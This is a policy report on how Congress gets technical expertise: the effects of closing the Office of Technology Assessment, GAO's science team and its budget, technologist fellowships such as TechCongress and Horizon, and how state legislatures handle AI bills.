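According to the Congressional Research Service, critics mainly argued that OTA duplicated work that GAO, the Service itself, the National Academies and universities could do if Congress asked. They also said that its reports were slow and costly, that some were biased, and that the office served only a small group of members. OTA's defenders answered that its work was balanced and authoritative, and that Congress would lose independent advice without it. In the 1972 debate on creating the office, Representative Chuck Mosher had described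 Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies.

Closing OTA saved about $45 million a year in today's money, according to Transformer. The argument that OTA duplicated other agencies' work looks weaker in hindsight, because GAO didn't produce technology assessments until 2002, and Congress had to tell it to build up the skill. Congress also never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and reappointing its board and advisory council.

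### Who testified before and after

Ban, Park and You (2024) examined whether the closure changed which witnesses House committees invited, in *Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information*, a chapter of their book *Hearings on the Hill*. Their earlier article, *How Are Politicians Informed?*, gives the full analysis. They collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, and sorted them into 18 types. "Research" witnesses worked for a university or a think tank.

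Ban and colleagues treated the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology as the ones affected by the closure, and the rest of the House as the comparison group. Those two committees had relied on OTA much more than others, asking for 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Committee on Small Business asked for one. Simply comparing hearings before and after 1995 would be misleading, because so much else in the House changed that year.

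This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose research witnesses fall from 11 to 8 percent of all witnesses at the two committees that used OTA heavily, and rise from 7 to 8 percent at the other committees. The estimated effect is a fall of four percentage points, because the heavy users fell by three while the others rose by one. Anything that changed all committees equally, such as a general trend towards inviting more academics, cancels out. The method assumes that the share of research witnesses would have changed by the same amount in both groups if OTA had stayed open.

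The real estimates cover six two-year Congresses. Each one shows how far the two committees had moved since 1987–88, compared with the others.

| Years | Research witnesses, percentage points (95% interval) | Witnesses per hearing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | +0.1 (−1.2 to 1.3) | −0.7 (−1.7 to 0.3) |
| 1991–92 | +0.4 (−3.5 to 4.3) | 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.2) |
| 1993–94 | +0.6 (−1.5 to 2.8) | −0.2 (−2.1 to 1.7) |
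| 1995–96 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.2) | −2.0 (−3.3 to −0.7) |
| 1997–98 | −1.7 (−3.4 to −0.1) | −0.6 (−2.2 to 1.1) |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 (−5.7 to −1.7) | −1.2 (−2.8 to 0.4) |

Before 1995 the two groups moved together, which supports the assumption. Afterwards the two committees heard from relatively fewer research witnesses in all three Congresses, but the drop in the total number of witnesses was clear only in 1995–96.

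Ban and colleagues report that research witnesses fell by at least 24 percent. That figure is the smallest of the three drops, for 1997–98, divided by the average pre-reform share of 7.3 percent. The same calculation gives 63 percent for 1995–96 and 51 percent for 1999–2000. The two committees seem to have started with a research share about four points higher than other committees', though that estimate is imprecise. So if 7.3 percent is the House-wide average, the proportional fall at the two committees was smaller than these figures suggest.

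Part of the gap comes from the other committees, whose research share rose by about a point after 1995. That rise could be chance, but it accounts for more than half of the gap in 1997–98. The two committees' share was only about 0.6 points below its own past level in those years, compared with 3.5 points below in 1995–96 and 3 points below in 1999–2000.

### What OTA's staff had been doing

Ban and colleagues found that committees invited fewer outside experts after losing their in-house ones, although they had considered the possibility that committees would invite more. They attribute the drop to the loss of OTA's staff, who had known the scientists in each field and helped committees choose among them. Finding a good technical witness takes time, and the committee aides who might have taken over the job were losing their own positions.

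If this is right, in-house and outside expertise complement each other. Congress would still need its own AI specialists even though it can call on the best researchers in the country, because someone has to know which researchers to call and whether a confident witness is speaking for most of the field.

The effects of the closure are hard to separate from those of the cut in committee staff, though. The method removes the effect of the staff cuts only if they hurt all committees equally, and they may have hurt committees with technical subjects more, because witnesses on those subjects are harder to find. In that case, research witnesses would have become scarcer at those two committees even if OTA had stayed open.

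The largest fall came in the Congress that began in January 1995, but OTA had its normal budget until the end of that September. The staff cuts and new committee chairs arrived in January, so they may explain some of the fall. A chair has the final say over who testifies, and a Republican chair of the science committee might have wanted different witnesses from a Democratic one for reasons unrelated to OTA. The affected group also had only two committees, and standard errors calculated from so few tend to be too small.

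Senate data could help separate the effect of closing OTA from the effect of the staff cuts, but the analysis covers only the House. OTA served both chambers, but Senate committees lost about 16 percent of their staff in 1995, half the share that House committees lost. If Senate committees that had relied on OTA also heard from fewer research witnesses, the closure would seem the more likely cause.

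The decline in "technical and scientific witnesses" reported in the chapter's summary is based on witnesses' employers, not their expertise. A think tank's tax economist counts as a research witness, and an engineer from Ford counts as a business witness. Employer is still a reasonable guide to how much analysis a committee hears. In House hearings from 1997 to 2016, witnesses from universities, think tanks and government agencies used the highest proportion of analytical words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest.

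### Fewer experts at hearings, but later laws?

The study also suggests how losing OTA might have delayed laws. House committees give researchers a somewhat larger share of the witness list when they are exploring a subject. That share averages 9.3 percent and is about two points lower at hearings on a specific bill. At those hearings, committees turn more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell them who will support the bill. So the closure may have done the most harm while committees were still deciding whether a problem needed a law.

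But Ban and colleagues didn't track what happened to any bill, and a committee that hears from fewer academics won't necessarily act later. Much of what happens at a hearing is for show, and a committee can also gather information by telephone. A chair who has already decided what to do may move faster without professors raising difficulties. In 1995, when the two committees that had relied on OTA began to hear from fewer researchers, the House voted on every item in the Contract with America within its first hundred days. It moved quickly because its leaders knew what they wanted, but the witness records can't show whether those leaders understood the subjects well enough.

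### GAO takes over the work

In 2002, GAO began producing its own technology assessments, and by 2019 it had finished 16, fewer than one a year. In January 2019, with Congress's support, it set up a separate team for the work, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team started with 49 people and planned to grow to 140. GAO (2022) counted 129 in July 2022, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, including 42 PhDs. That is more than OTA's permanent staff, though OTA also had contractors.

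The science team may be smaller now. GAO as a whole had 3,353 full-time posts in 2026, down from 3,556 a year earlier, according to its acting head's Senate testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026). FedScoop reported that more than 120 employees had taken a first round of early-retirement and buyout offers, and that GAO's information technology group was hit particularly hard. That group is separate from the science team, but it does GAO's cybersecurity work.

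Since 2019 the science team has worked much faster than GAO did before. It published 32 assessments by February 2025, or about five a year, and recently began issuing some shorter ones. It also writes two-page summaries of a technology, which take about three months. It reviews draft bills, analyses data and helps members prepare for hearings, sometimes within 24 hours, and did over 90 of these consultations in 2024.

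GAO as a whole reports a much larger number, 640 instances of technical assistance in fiscal year 2025, but "technical" here has little to do with technology. The total includes briefings on old audits and comments on all kinds of bills, and 218 of the instances were about the law on government spending.

Unlike OTA, GAO often starts technology assessments itself to anticipate what several committees will need, as it did with fusion energy in 2023. This difference could matter for early warning. GAO has also begun to publish papers on technologies that may matter in the long term. The first two covered gene editing, manufacturing in space, biodegradable plastics, neural implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit. But requests and legal mandates from Congress take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, which leaves little for this kind of work.

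Brown listed 44 technology assessments, some of them unfinished, and eight have AI in their titles. Four of the eight are about using AI in medical diagnosis, medical services, drug development and natural disaster forecasting, and one is about cybersecurity. The other three cover generative AI's commercial development, its training, and its effects on people and the environment. Judging by the titles, none is mainly about whether the most capable models could cause severe harm, the subject Congress would need help with to write an AI risk law. GAO's assessments set out policy options, as OTA's did, and leave the choice to members.

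Kevin Kosar told Transformer that GAO's team is "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement for OTA. When the writer Matthew Mittelsteadt criticised the team's capacity in The Hill in 2022, GAO replied that his view was out of date because the team had tripled in size in three years.

### Attempts to rebuild an office

In 2018, Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a new body to advise it on science and technology. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organization that studies how government works, did the study and reported in October 2019. It looked at six kinds of support and found gaps in four, including horizon scanning, which means looking out for technologies that will matter later. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser.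 It didn't evaluate reopening OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO for the same purpose since 2002.

The House tried to reopen OTA anyway by including $6 million for it in that year's spending bill, but the final law provided nothing. Congress didn't create the adviser's office either. GAO now considers that it has "substantially closed" the four gaps, but it is judging its own work.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, revived the idea of an adviser in a July 2026 draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from GAO's science team. The adviser's staff would answer questions from any member, help committees recruit specialists, and keep a database of fellows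 and fellowship openings. They would also hold monthly briefings with contributions from leaders of technology companies, which already have many ways to reach Congress. Either chamber could remove the adviser with a resolution, so the office would need the support of both, much as OTA did.

The draft doesn't include a budget. A companion draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write GAO's science team into law, protect its research independence, and require it to tell every member at the start of each Congress which new technologies it could analyse. It would authorise $13.4 million a year, enough for about 60 people at GAO's average staff cost of about $220,000. That is roughly a third of the team's projected size. Unless the money were added to what GAO already spends, the bill could protect the team in law but leave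 it much smaller.

These drafts and H.R. 10946, the bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, are competing designs. One would put experts inside an existing agency, one would add a coordinator, and one would create a new office. None has become law.

### A budget fight about something else

While some members were designing new offices, others were trying to shrink GAO. In 2025, GAO asked for $933 million for the following year, a 15 percent increase, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Wants 15% Budget Jump for Staff Adds, Fraud, Cyber Work*. House appropriators instead proposed cutting its budget by about half. Gene Dodaro, who then ran GAO, warned in a letter reported by MeriTalk that the cut would mean losing at least 2,200 people, or 63 percent of the staff, and would reverse Congress's own instructions to build up in-house expertise in science and technology. The Center for Study of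 Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reports that officials feared technology assessment would end altogether, and uses that threat to argue for bringing back OTA.

The cut didn't become law. Congress gave GAO $811.9 million, the same as the year before. That still meant fewer staff, because salaries and health insurance cost more each year.

The House tried again to cut GAO's budget in 2026. Its appropriations subcommittee approved a $200 million cut on 30 April, which would eliminate about 1,000 jobs according to POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026). Senate Republicans' November draft instead offered the $860 million GAO had requested, nearly 6 percent more than the year before, according to Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026). That would still pay for about 140 fewer posts than in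 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposed text dated 8 December, would set the legislative branch's budget for the full year but extend most other agencies' funding only until 19 March 2027.

GAO has accused the White House of breaking budget laws, and the House bill would have stopped GAO's head from suing over withheld spending without Congress's permission. This fight has very little to do with technology, and the science team is exposed to it only because the team belongs to an auditor. OTA's critics had named GAO as one of the places that could do OTA's work, and Congress eventually put the work there. That probably saved money on administration, but it also means Congress could lose its AI specialists because of a dispute over a President's spending.

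### Is the problem that members don't want experts?

If Kosar is right that Congress doesn't want to pay for more expertise, and Erica Goldman is right that OTA closed for lack of use, then Congress is short of technical staff mostly because its members don't want technical advice. In that case, hiring more staff won't make Congress act sooner on AI, because those same members would have to act on the advice.

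Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment would now need closer to $100 million a year. That is about 2 percent of the $5.3 billion in the Senate's draft spending bill for the legislative branch, which excludes the House's own funding. The same draft would increase Capitol Police funding by nearly $83 million in a single year. Members have good reason to worry about their safety, but these figures make it hard to believe that Congress can't afford experts.

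Members' use of GAO also supports them. GAO gave about 90 quick consultations in 2024, roughly one for every six members of Congress, and some presumably went to committees. GAO says it had responded to every request on science and technology by early 2025, so few members seem to be waiting for technical advice.

Low use has other explanations, though. GAO has to prioritize requests, so a junior member may not bother to ask. GAO seems aware of this, because it has started assigning senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who don't lead a committee or subcommittee. Members may also not know what to ask for. If a member tells staff only that they want to do something about AI, the staff will struggle to frame a question that GAO can answer.

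Witness records show that committees heard from fewer researchers after OTA closed. If their demand for expert advice were fixed, they should have looked for it elsewhere, so wanting such advice may depend partly on having someone nearby who can explain why it would help. The leaders who closed OTA may have wanted less expert advice of every kind, which could also explain the drop. Both explanations could easily be true.

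The members of Congress who would use an expert office are often not the ones who decide its budget. Between 1990 and 1995, the two House committees that used OTA most asked it for dozens of reports, and party leaders closed it anyway. Members also disagree about funding. The Democratic House of 2019 voted money to reopen OTA, while the Republican House of 2025 tried to halve GAO's budget, and Senate Republicans then offered GAO everything it had requested. House Republicans want some expertise too. MeriTalk's *House GOP Leaders Seek GAO Review of AI Laws Nationwide* reports that Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, and Jay Obernolte asked GAO to review the federal and state laws that already apply to AI and to identify gaps and overlaps.

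The demand argument therefore explains well why Congress has so few experts, but it is a weaker reason not to hire any. GAO needed more than three years to expand its science team from 49 people to 129, even with money and support. If most members want advice on AI only after a serious accident, an office set up then will still be recruiting while they write the law. To have experts ready, Congress would have to fund them through several budgets before most members saw a need for them.

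## Do fellowships that place technologists in Congress change what it does?

Outside organisations already pay for technologists to work in Congress as fellows, so members don't always have to wait for Congress to fund a technical expert. A member can try out a technologist without giving up a staff post. Several of these programmes have run for more than a decade, which should be long enough to find out whether they change legislation, but hardly anyone has studied this.

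### How a placement works

Travis Moore founded TechCongress because he had once needed a technologist and couldn't find one. In 2013, when he worked for Representative Henry Waxman, the House was about to vote on a bill about sharing information on cyber threats. Moore wanted to know what counted as personal information and what it would mean for a company to anonymise it. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, Moore (2021) recalled that nobody on Capitol Hill could help, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. He estimated in 2021 that fewer than 20 of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology.

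TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people since 2015 (Khan, 2026, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*). Sixteen fellows began in January 2026 with three weeks of training in how bills become law, how to write a memo and how to plan a hearing (TechCongress, 2026). TechCongress then sends their names and biographies to congressional offices, which interview whomever they choose and make offers. Each office can take one fellow, and a fellow with several offers chooses between them. Equal numbers of fellows go to Democrats and Republicans.

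Fellows cost the office nothing. Congressional rules forbid an office from adding to a fellow's stipend, according to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*. Ethics rules also say that fellows shouldn't replace permanent employees, so TechCongress doesn't let an office host its fellows two years in a row. TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists a stipend of $96,750 for experienced fellows.

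The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a newer programme focused on AI and biotechnology. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, before they and the host organisations choose each other. Many never work in Congress, because Horizon also places people in executive agencies and think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon added a level in 2026 for people with at least 12 years' experience, and it now also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who already know government and can start sooner.

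Most of these schemes are modeled on the fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). It has nearly 4,000 current and former fellows, according to AAAS's *Program History*, and supports more than 250 a year across all three branches of government, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*. Professional societies pay for many of the fellows in Congress. One of them, the engineers' society IEEE-USA, offers a $95,000 stipend. Its fellows are employees of neither the society nor Congress, according to IEEE-USA's *General Information*.

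California copied the AAAS model for its state legislature in 2009. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation offered a matching grant of $3.5 million over five years (Alberts, Brady and colleagues, 2025, *15 Years of California's Science & Technology Policy Fellowship*).

| Programme | Where fellows work | Usual length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | All three branches of the federal government | One year | Scientific societies and federal agencies |
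| California | State legislature | One year | Foundations and other donors |
| TechCongress | Congress | One year | Donors, through TechCongress |
| Horizon | Congress, executive agencies and think tanks | One to two years | Foundations and individual donors |
| Technology and National Security Fellowship | Defense Department or a congressional office | One year | Defense Department |

These programmes also supply Congress with people who aren't AI specialists. TechCongress used to look for people with science or engineering degrees, but Khan writes that it now also takes journalists, economists and public health researchers, and recruits particularly in climate and energy, government services, and research policy. Someone who knows how benefit claims move through a government website may be what an office needs, but probably can't tell it whether a test for dangerous AI capabilities works.

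### What fellows do once they arrive

The most detailed look at what fellows do in Congress is *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation of the TechCongress fellowship. Shorr interviewed ten fellows from its first three classes and seven senior staff who had supervised them.

Seven of the ten fellows had written letters to agencies or companies, six had helped prepare hearings, and five had sat in on meetings with lobbyists and other visitors. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. Shorr attributes this to how hard bills are and how long they take. A fellow who arrives in an office in February or March and leaves at the end of the year will rarely see a bill through.

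Technical knowledge helped most clearly in meetings. Shorr calls the fellows "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors", because they could tell when a visitor's technical claims were wrong. In their first month, one fellow noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. A senior manager said another fellow "just made us so much faster". That is the closest anyone in the evaluation came to saying that technical staff save time, but the manager was describing the office's general work, not work on a law.

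One fellow apparently slowed legislation on purpose, calling other offices whose technology proposals seemed misguided and trying, sometimes successfully, to talk them out of going ahead. If the proposals were as bad as the fellow thought, Congress was better off, although anyone judging by the number of bills would see a loss.

Another fellow doubted that engineering knowledge mattered much, and credited their own success to being "an activist more than a technologist". Supervisors made a similar point about practical judgement, and one said fellows often don't know how to weigh a policy's political appeal. This fits the payroll studies, in which connections and knowing how Congress works seemed to matter more than formal education.

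The interviews are good evidence that offices like having fellows but poor evidence of what fellows change, partly because everyone Shorr interviewed had chosen to be a fellow or had supervised one. Moore helped shape the evaluation. Shorr says it didn't focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses, and he put his comments on how TechCongress runs itself in a separate, confidential report. Half of the fellows were only about three months into their year.

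The biggest gap is that nobody interviewed an office without a fellow. Supervisors and fellows said that in seven of the ten cases, the office took a fellow because of the member's committee assignments, so many of these offices were already going to deal with technology. They might have written the same letters without a fellow, but more slowly or with more mistakes.

### How many fellows stay?

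TechCongress also hopes to persuade offices to create permanent technical jobs. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 30 of its 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff and that five more were joining them in 2025, for a total of about 27 percent. Two of the five went to committees, and two list AI among their subjects.

The post describes 35 alumni as "serving as staffers", but that total seems to include people who have since left Congress. If former fellows are now taking five jobs a year and stay a little over two years, like the average House aide, about ten or eleven would be working in Congress at any time. Committee and Senate staff may stay longer, so the real number could well be higher. Even if all 35 were still there, they would be about 1 percent of legislative staff.

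Still, that would be more than Moore's 2021 estimate of the total number of technologists. It is probably the best-supported benefit of the fellowships beyond the help that offices get during the year, although nobody knows how many of the 35 would have found a job in Congress without TechCongress. Moore told the committee that 865 technologists had applied to his programmes in the previous year, so many people were interested in working there.

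Horizon's figures are harder to use. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page written for potential donors, says that every fellow who had finished when it was written had stayed in policy or public service. That category can include think tanks, so the figure doesn't show how many worked for Congress. Horizon also looks for people who will accept government pay in the long run, so many fellows might have gone into policy without the program.

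Pay may be one reason fellows leave Congress. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists a Horizon fellow's pay as $113,000 a year, well above the median of $78,605 for a House legislative assistant. Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary, but a fellow who moves to a typical job in a House office would still take a large pay cut.

Fellowships can also discourage offices from hiring technologists, because an office that can get a free engineer every other year has less reason to give up a staff post for one. TechCongress hopes for the opposite effect. Kevin Kosar wants Congress to hire its own experts, but he told Transformer that privately funded fellowships do good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that government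 needs permanent staff with technical skills.

According to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin 2026), no House member seems to employ anyone in their personal office who works only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, will be the first, and is recruiting a fellow for the job himself. Before filling it, he introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make AI developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he co-sponsored one that would require them to be able to shut down their models.

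### Have fellows changed any laws?

On its website, TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to organise the May 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified about AI. It also credits them with helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies, managing an investigation into a Facebook whistleblower's allegations, and "driving enactment" of a 2021 law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang.

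The Altman hearing is the most relevant to AI risk. It took place less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most of Washington wanted to hear from Altman. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had hosted a TechCongress fellow as early as 2018, so he didn't need a fellow in 2023 to interest him in technology. A fellow may well have improved the questions, and perhaps brought the date forward by a few weeks. By that autumn Blumenthal was backing a plan to license AI developers, but in December 2026 licensing was still only a proposal.

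The claim about the forced labour law is bolder, because Congress enacted it. But the House had passed a version by 428 votes to 1. Someone still had to settle the differences with the Senate, and a determined fellow could have helped, but such a popular bill might have passed anyway.

Anna Lenhart worked on the House antitrust subcommittee's monopolies investigation, which had begun in 2019, as a TechCongress fellow in 2020, and she stayed in Congress until 2023. In *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, Lenhart (2026) recalls that the subcommittee collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people over 16 months, and that its questions caught the companies' chief executives off guard. She credits committee staff and cites the investigation as a reason for Congress to hire more of them. The privacy bill she saw committee staff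 draft in 2022 never became law.

These examples also show why counting laws would overstate the fellowships' effect. TechCongress's list of past hosts includes Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's AI work with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer in 2023. It also includes Lori Trahan, co-author of the Great American AI Act. Members like these were probably more inclined than others both to ask for a fellow and to act on AI.

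The older programmes could have provided better evidence, but nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the AAAS or state fellowships that measures bills or votes. The programmes' accounts consist mostly of alumni counts and the recollections of fellows and their hosts. The account of California's programme comes from people who founded, ran or advised it. In *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former member of the California Assembly who has a doctorate in astrophysics and employed several fellows agrees that the programme has brought significant benefits. That training makes the former member unusually able to judge a fellow's science, but also one of the legislators least likely to need a fellow's help with it.

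### Who pays, and does it matter?

Horizon has attracted the most criticism, because of its donors. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophe from AI, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject, and Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

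The criticism combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The funding is easy to confirm. Open Philanthropy (2022) lists a grant of $2,869,940 for the first class of the fellowship that became Horizon, and files it under both risks from advanced AI and biosecurity. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest donor, at $11.8 million, was Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

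The claim that the industry is behind the fellowships is weaker. In Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of POGO accuses the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" and calls this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and funding a company is not the same as working for it. Former employees of AI companies can be a real problem, as with any revolving door, though Zwetsloot replies that some are quite critical of the companies they left. fundsforNGOs reports that Horizon says it takes no corporate money, but that wouldn't rule out gifts from people who made their fortunes in technology.

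No published evidence shows that donors direct the fellows. Zwetsloot says that Horizon takes no policy positions, leaves the agenda to fellows and their host offices, and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. TechCongress doesn't steer fellows towards particular issues, but Shorr notes that it wants Congress to do more about technology in general.

Those policies don't fully answer the critics, because donors can influence a programme without giving orders. Open Philanthropy's original call for applicants described a fellowship on high-priority technologies, "especially AI and biotechnology". People who already worry about those technologies are more likely to apply, so even a programme that doesn't screen applicants for ideology, as Horizon says it doesn't, could end up with many like-minded fellows.

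By September 2026 the Trump administration was accusing effective altruism, the charitable movement with which critics associate Horizon, of promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. In 2023, critics had instead worried that the movement's donors would leave Congress with rules that were too weak. Both complaints assume that the fellows have considerable influence, which nobody has shown.

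If the administration is right about that influence, fellows might bring about an AI risk law sooner because of their fears rather than their technical knowledge. That would do little to support the case for technical expertise, since a worried activist with no technical training might have the same effect.

More disclosure would settle part of the argument. In 2021 Moore proposed that Congress publish a register of every fellow paid by an outside body, showing the amount, the host office, the original source of the money and any organisation it passed through. The original source matters because two of Horizon's three largest recorded funders, which together gave $14 million, are the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which mainly pass on other people's gifts. Moore also wanted to bar fellows from lobbying their host office for a year after they leave.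 The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) publicly lists programmes, including Horizon, but not who paid for each fellow.

Public money would end the reliance on donors, but it could leave Congress relying on the executive branch for expertise, as it did before OTA. For example, the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Congress authorised in its defence bill for 2020, is a Defense Department programme that places technologists in congressional offices that deal with defence.

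### A test the programmes could run

TechCongress's process for matching fellows with offices allows a fairly good test. When a fellow chooses between offers from two offices, both offices wanted the same person at the same time. Researchers could follow both for two years and record the dates of their first letters, hearings and bills on the fellow's subject. If fellows help offices act sooner, the office that got the fellow should usually reach each step first.

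Fellows don't choose offices at random. They may prefer the office that is busier with AI, which would then act first with or without them, so researchers would have to record both offices' earlier work on AI. A better study would ask fellows who like two offices equally to let a coin toss decide. Some losing offices would hire a different fellow. They should stay in the comparison, because dropping them would leave out the offices most eager to have a fellow, but keeping them would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

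The small number of fellows is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that 20 percent of offices that lose out on a fellow introduce a technology bill within a year, and that having a fellow raises this to 35 percent. A study would need about 135 offices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 15 placements a year, TechCongress would take nine years to place that many fellows. Researchers could reach that number sooner by including Horizon and AAAS fellows in Congress, or by asking past fellows which offers they turned down.

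Laws are too rare for this method to show whether fellows lead to an earlier AI risk law, though it could show whether they lead to earlier hearings and bills. If 1 percent of the offices that sought a fellow but didn't get one had such a bill enacted, and having a fellow doubled that rate, the study would need about 2,300 offices in each group, but Congress has only 535 voting members.

TechCongress bars offices from hosting fellows two years in a row, which would allow a second, cheaper study. If an office's work on technology drops back as soon as its fellow leaves, the fellow mainly provided extra labor, but if the office keeps asking better questions the following year, its permanent staff have probably learned something.

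## Do better-staffed state legislatures pass AI laws sooner?

Congress is a single legislature, so a study of its fellows can compare offices but can't show what a whole legislature would do with more expertise. The fifty states are the best natural comparison. They share a federal government, two main parties and much the same procedure, and they deal with the same AI companies, but their legislatures differ widely in pay and time in session. California's legislature works for most of the year and pays its members more than $120,000, while New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year. Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold regular sessions only every other year.

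Political scientists use the term "legislative professionalism" for how closely a legislature resembles a full-time, well-paid and well-staffed one. The usual measure, the Squire index, divides a legislature's pay, days in session and staff per member by the figures for Congress, then averages the three results. A legislature that pays a quarter as much as Congress, sits for half as many days and has a tenth as many staff per member scores (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.28. The average state legislator works in a legislature that scores 0.22, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026).

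The index is a poor measure of technical expertise. Only one of its three parts measures staff, and that part doesn't distinguish technical staff from other staff. Larger and richer states also tend to score higher, and they may pass more AI laws for other reasons.

### How many AI bills and laws there are

Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in their 2026 sessions, according to the startup advocacy group Engine (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July (*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). States passed more laws after that. In an announcement from a technology trade association, Jones names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states (*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation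 This Year*, 2026).

The numbers have grown rapidly. The figures for 2018 to 2022 come from Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

| Period | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 181 | 27 | Parinandi and colleagues |
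| 2024 | 634 | 99 | MultiState.ai |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | MultiState.ai |
| 2026 | over 1,500 | 109 by 1 July | Engine (bills), Brennen (laws) |

These totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. For 2025, IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites 589 bills about the private sector, a figure from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The Brookings Institution study *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) counts 385 AI-related bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers 210 that could affect how companies develop or use AI, leaving out hundreds that mention AI only in passing or set up a task force. Counts also vary within a single state. CAID (2026), a data centre at the University of Denver, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021, but AI is the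 main subject of only 38.

Very few of the laws are about AI risk. Of the 144 laws that MultiState.ai counted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates, 22 applied only to the government's own use of AI, and 28 placed duties on private developers or users of AI. Two of the 144, in California and New York, were safety laws for the most capable models. Illinois became the third state with such a law in 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bills have a similar mix. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme was governance of the public sector, with 223 bills.

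A study of "AI laws" therefore mostly covers laws on deepfakes, government software and task forces. It could still show whether well-staffed legislatures respond faster to new technology in general.

### When does a state pass its first AI law?

Of the four main statistical studies, only the one by Parinandi and colleagues models how soon each state acted. It uses an event history model to estimate the chance that a state without an AI law passes its first one in a given year. A state that passed its first AI law in 2020 is recorded as a "no" for 2017 through 2019 and a "yes" for 2020, then drops out of the data. A state that passed none is a "no" every year. If professional legislatures act sooner, they should have a higher chance of a "yes" in each year.

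Parinandi and colleagues thought better-staffed legislatures might pass AI laws sooner, since AI is hard to understand. They included the Squire index among 15 possible influences on adoption, along with unemployment, the size of the state's economy, party control and whether neighbouring states had already acted. They also ran a version in which a state could pass several AI laws, and another that predicted whether a state introduced a bill. In a fourth version, reported in the supplement to *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, they scored how far bills got, from 0 for no bill to 4 for the governor's approval.

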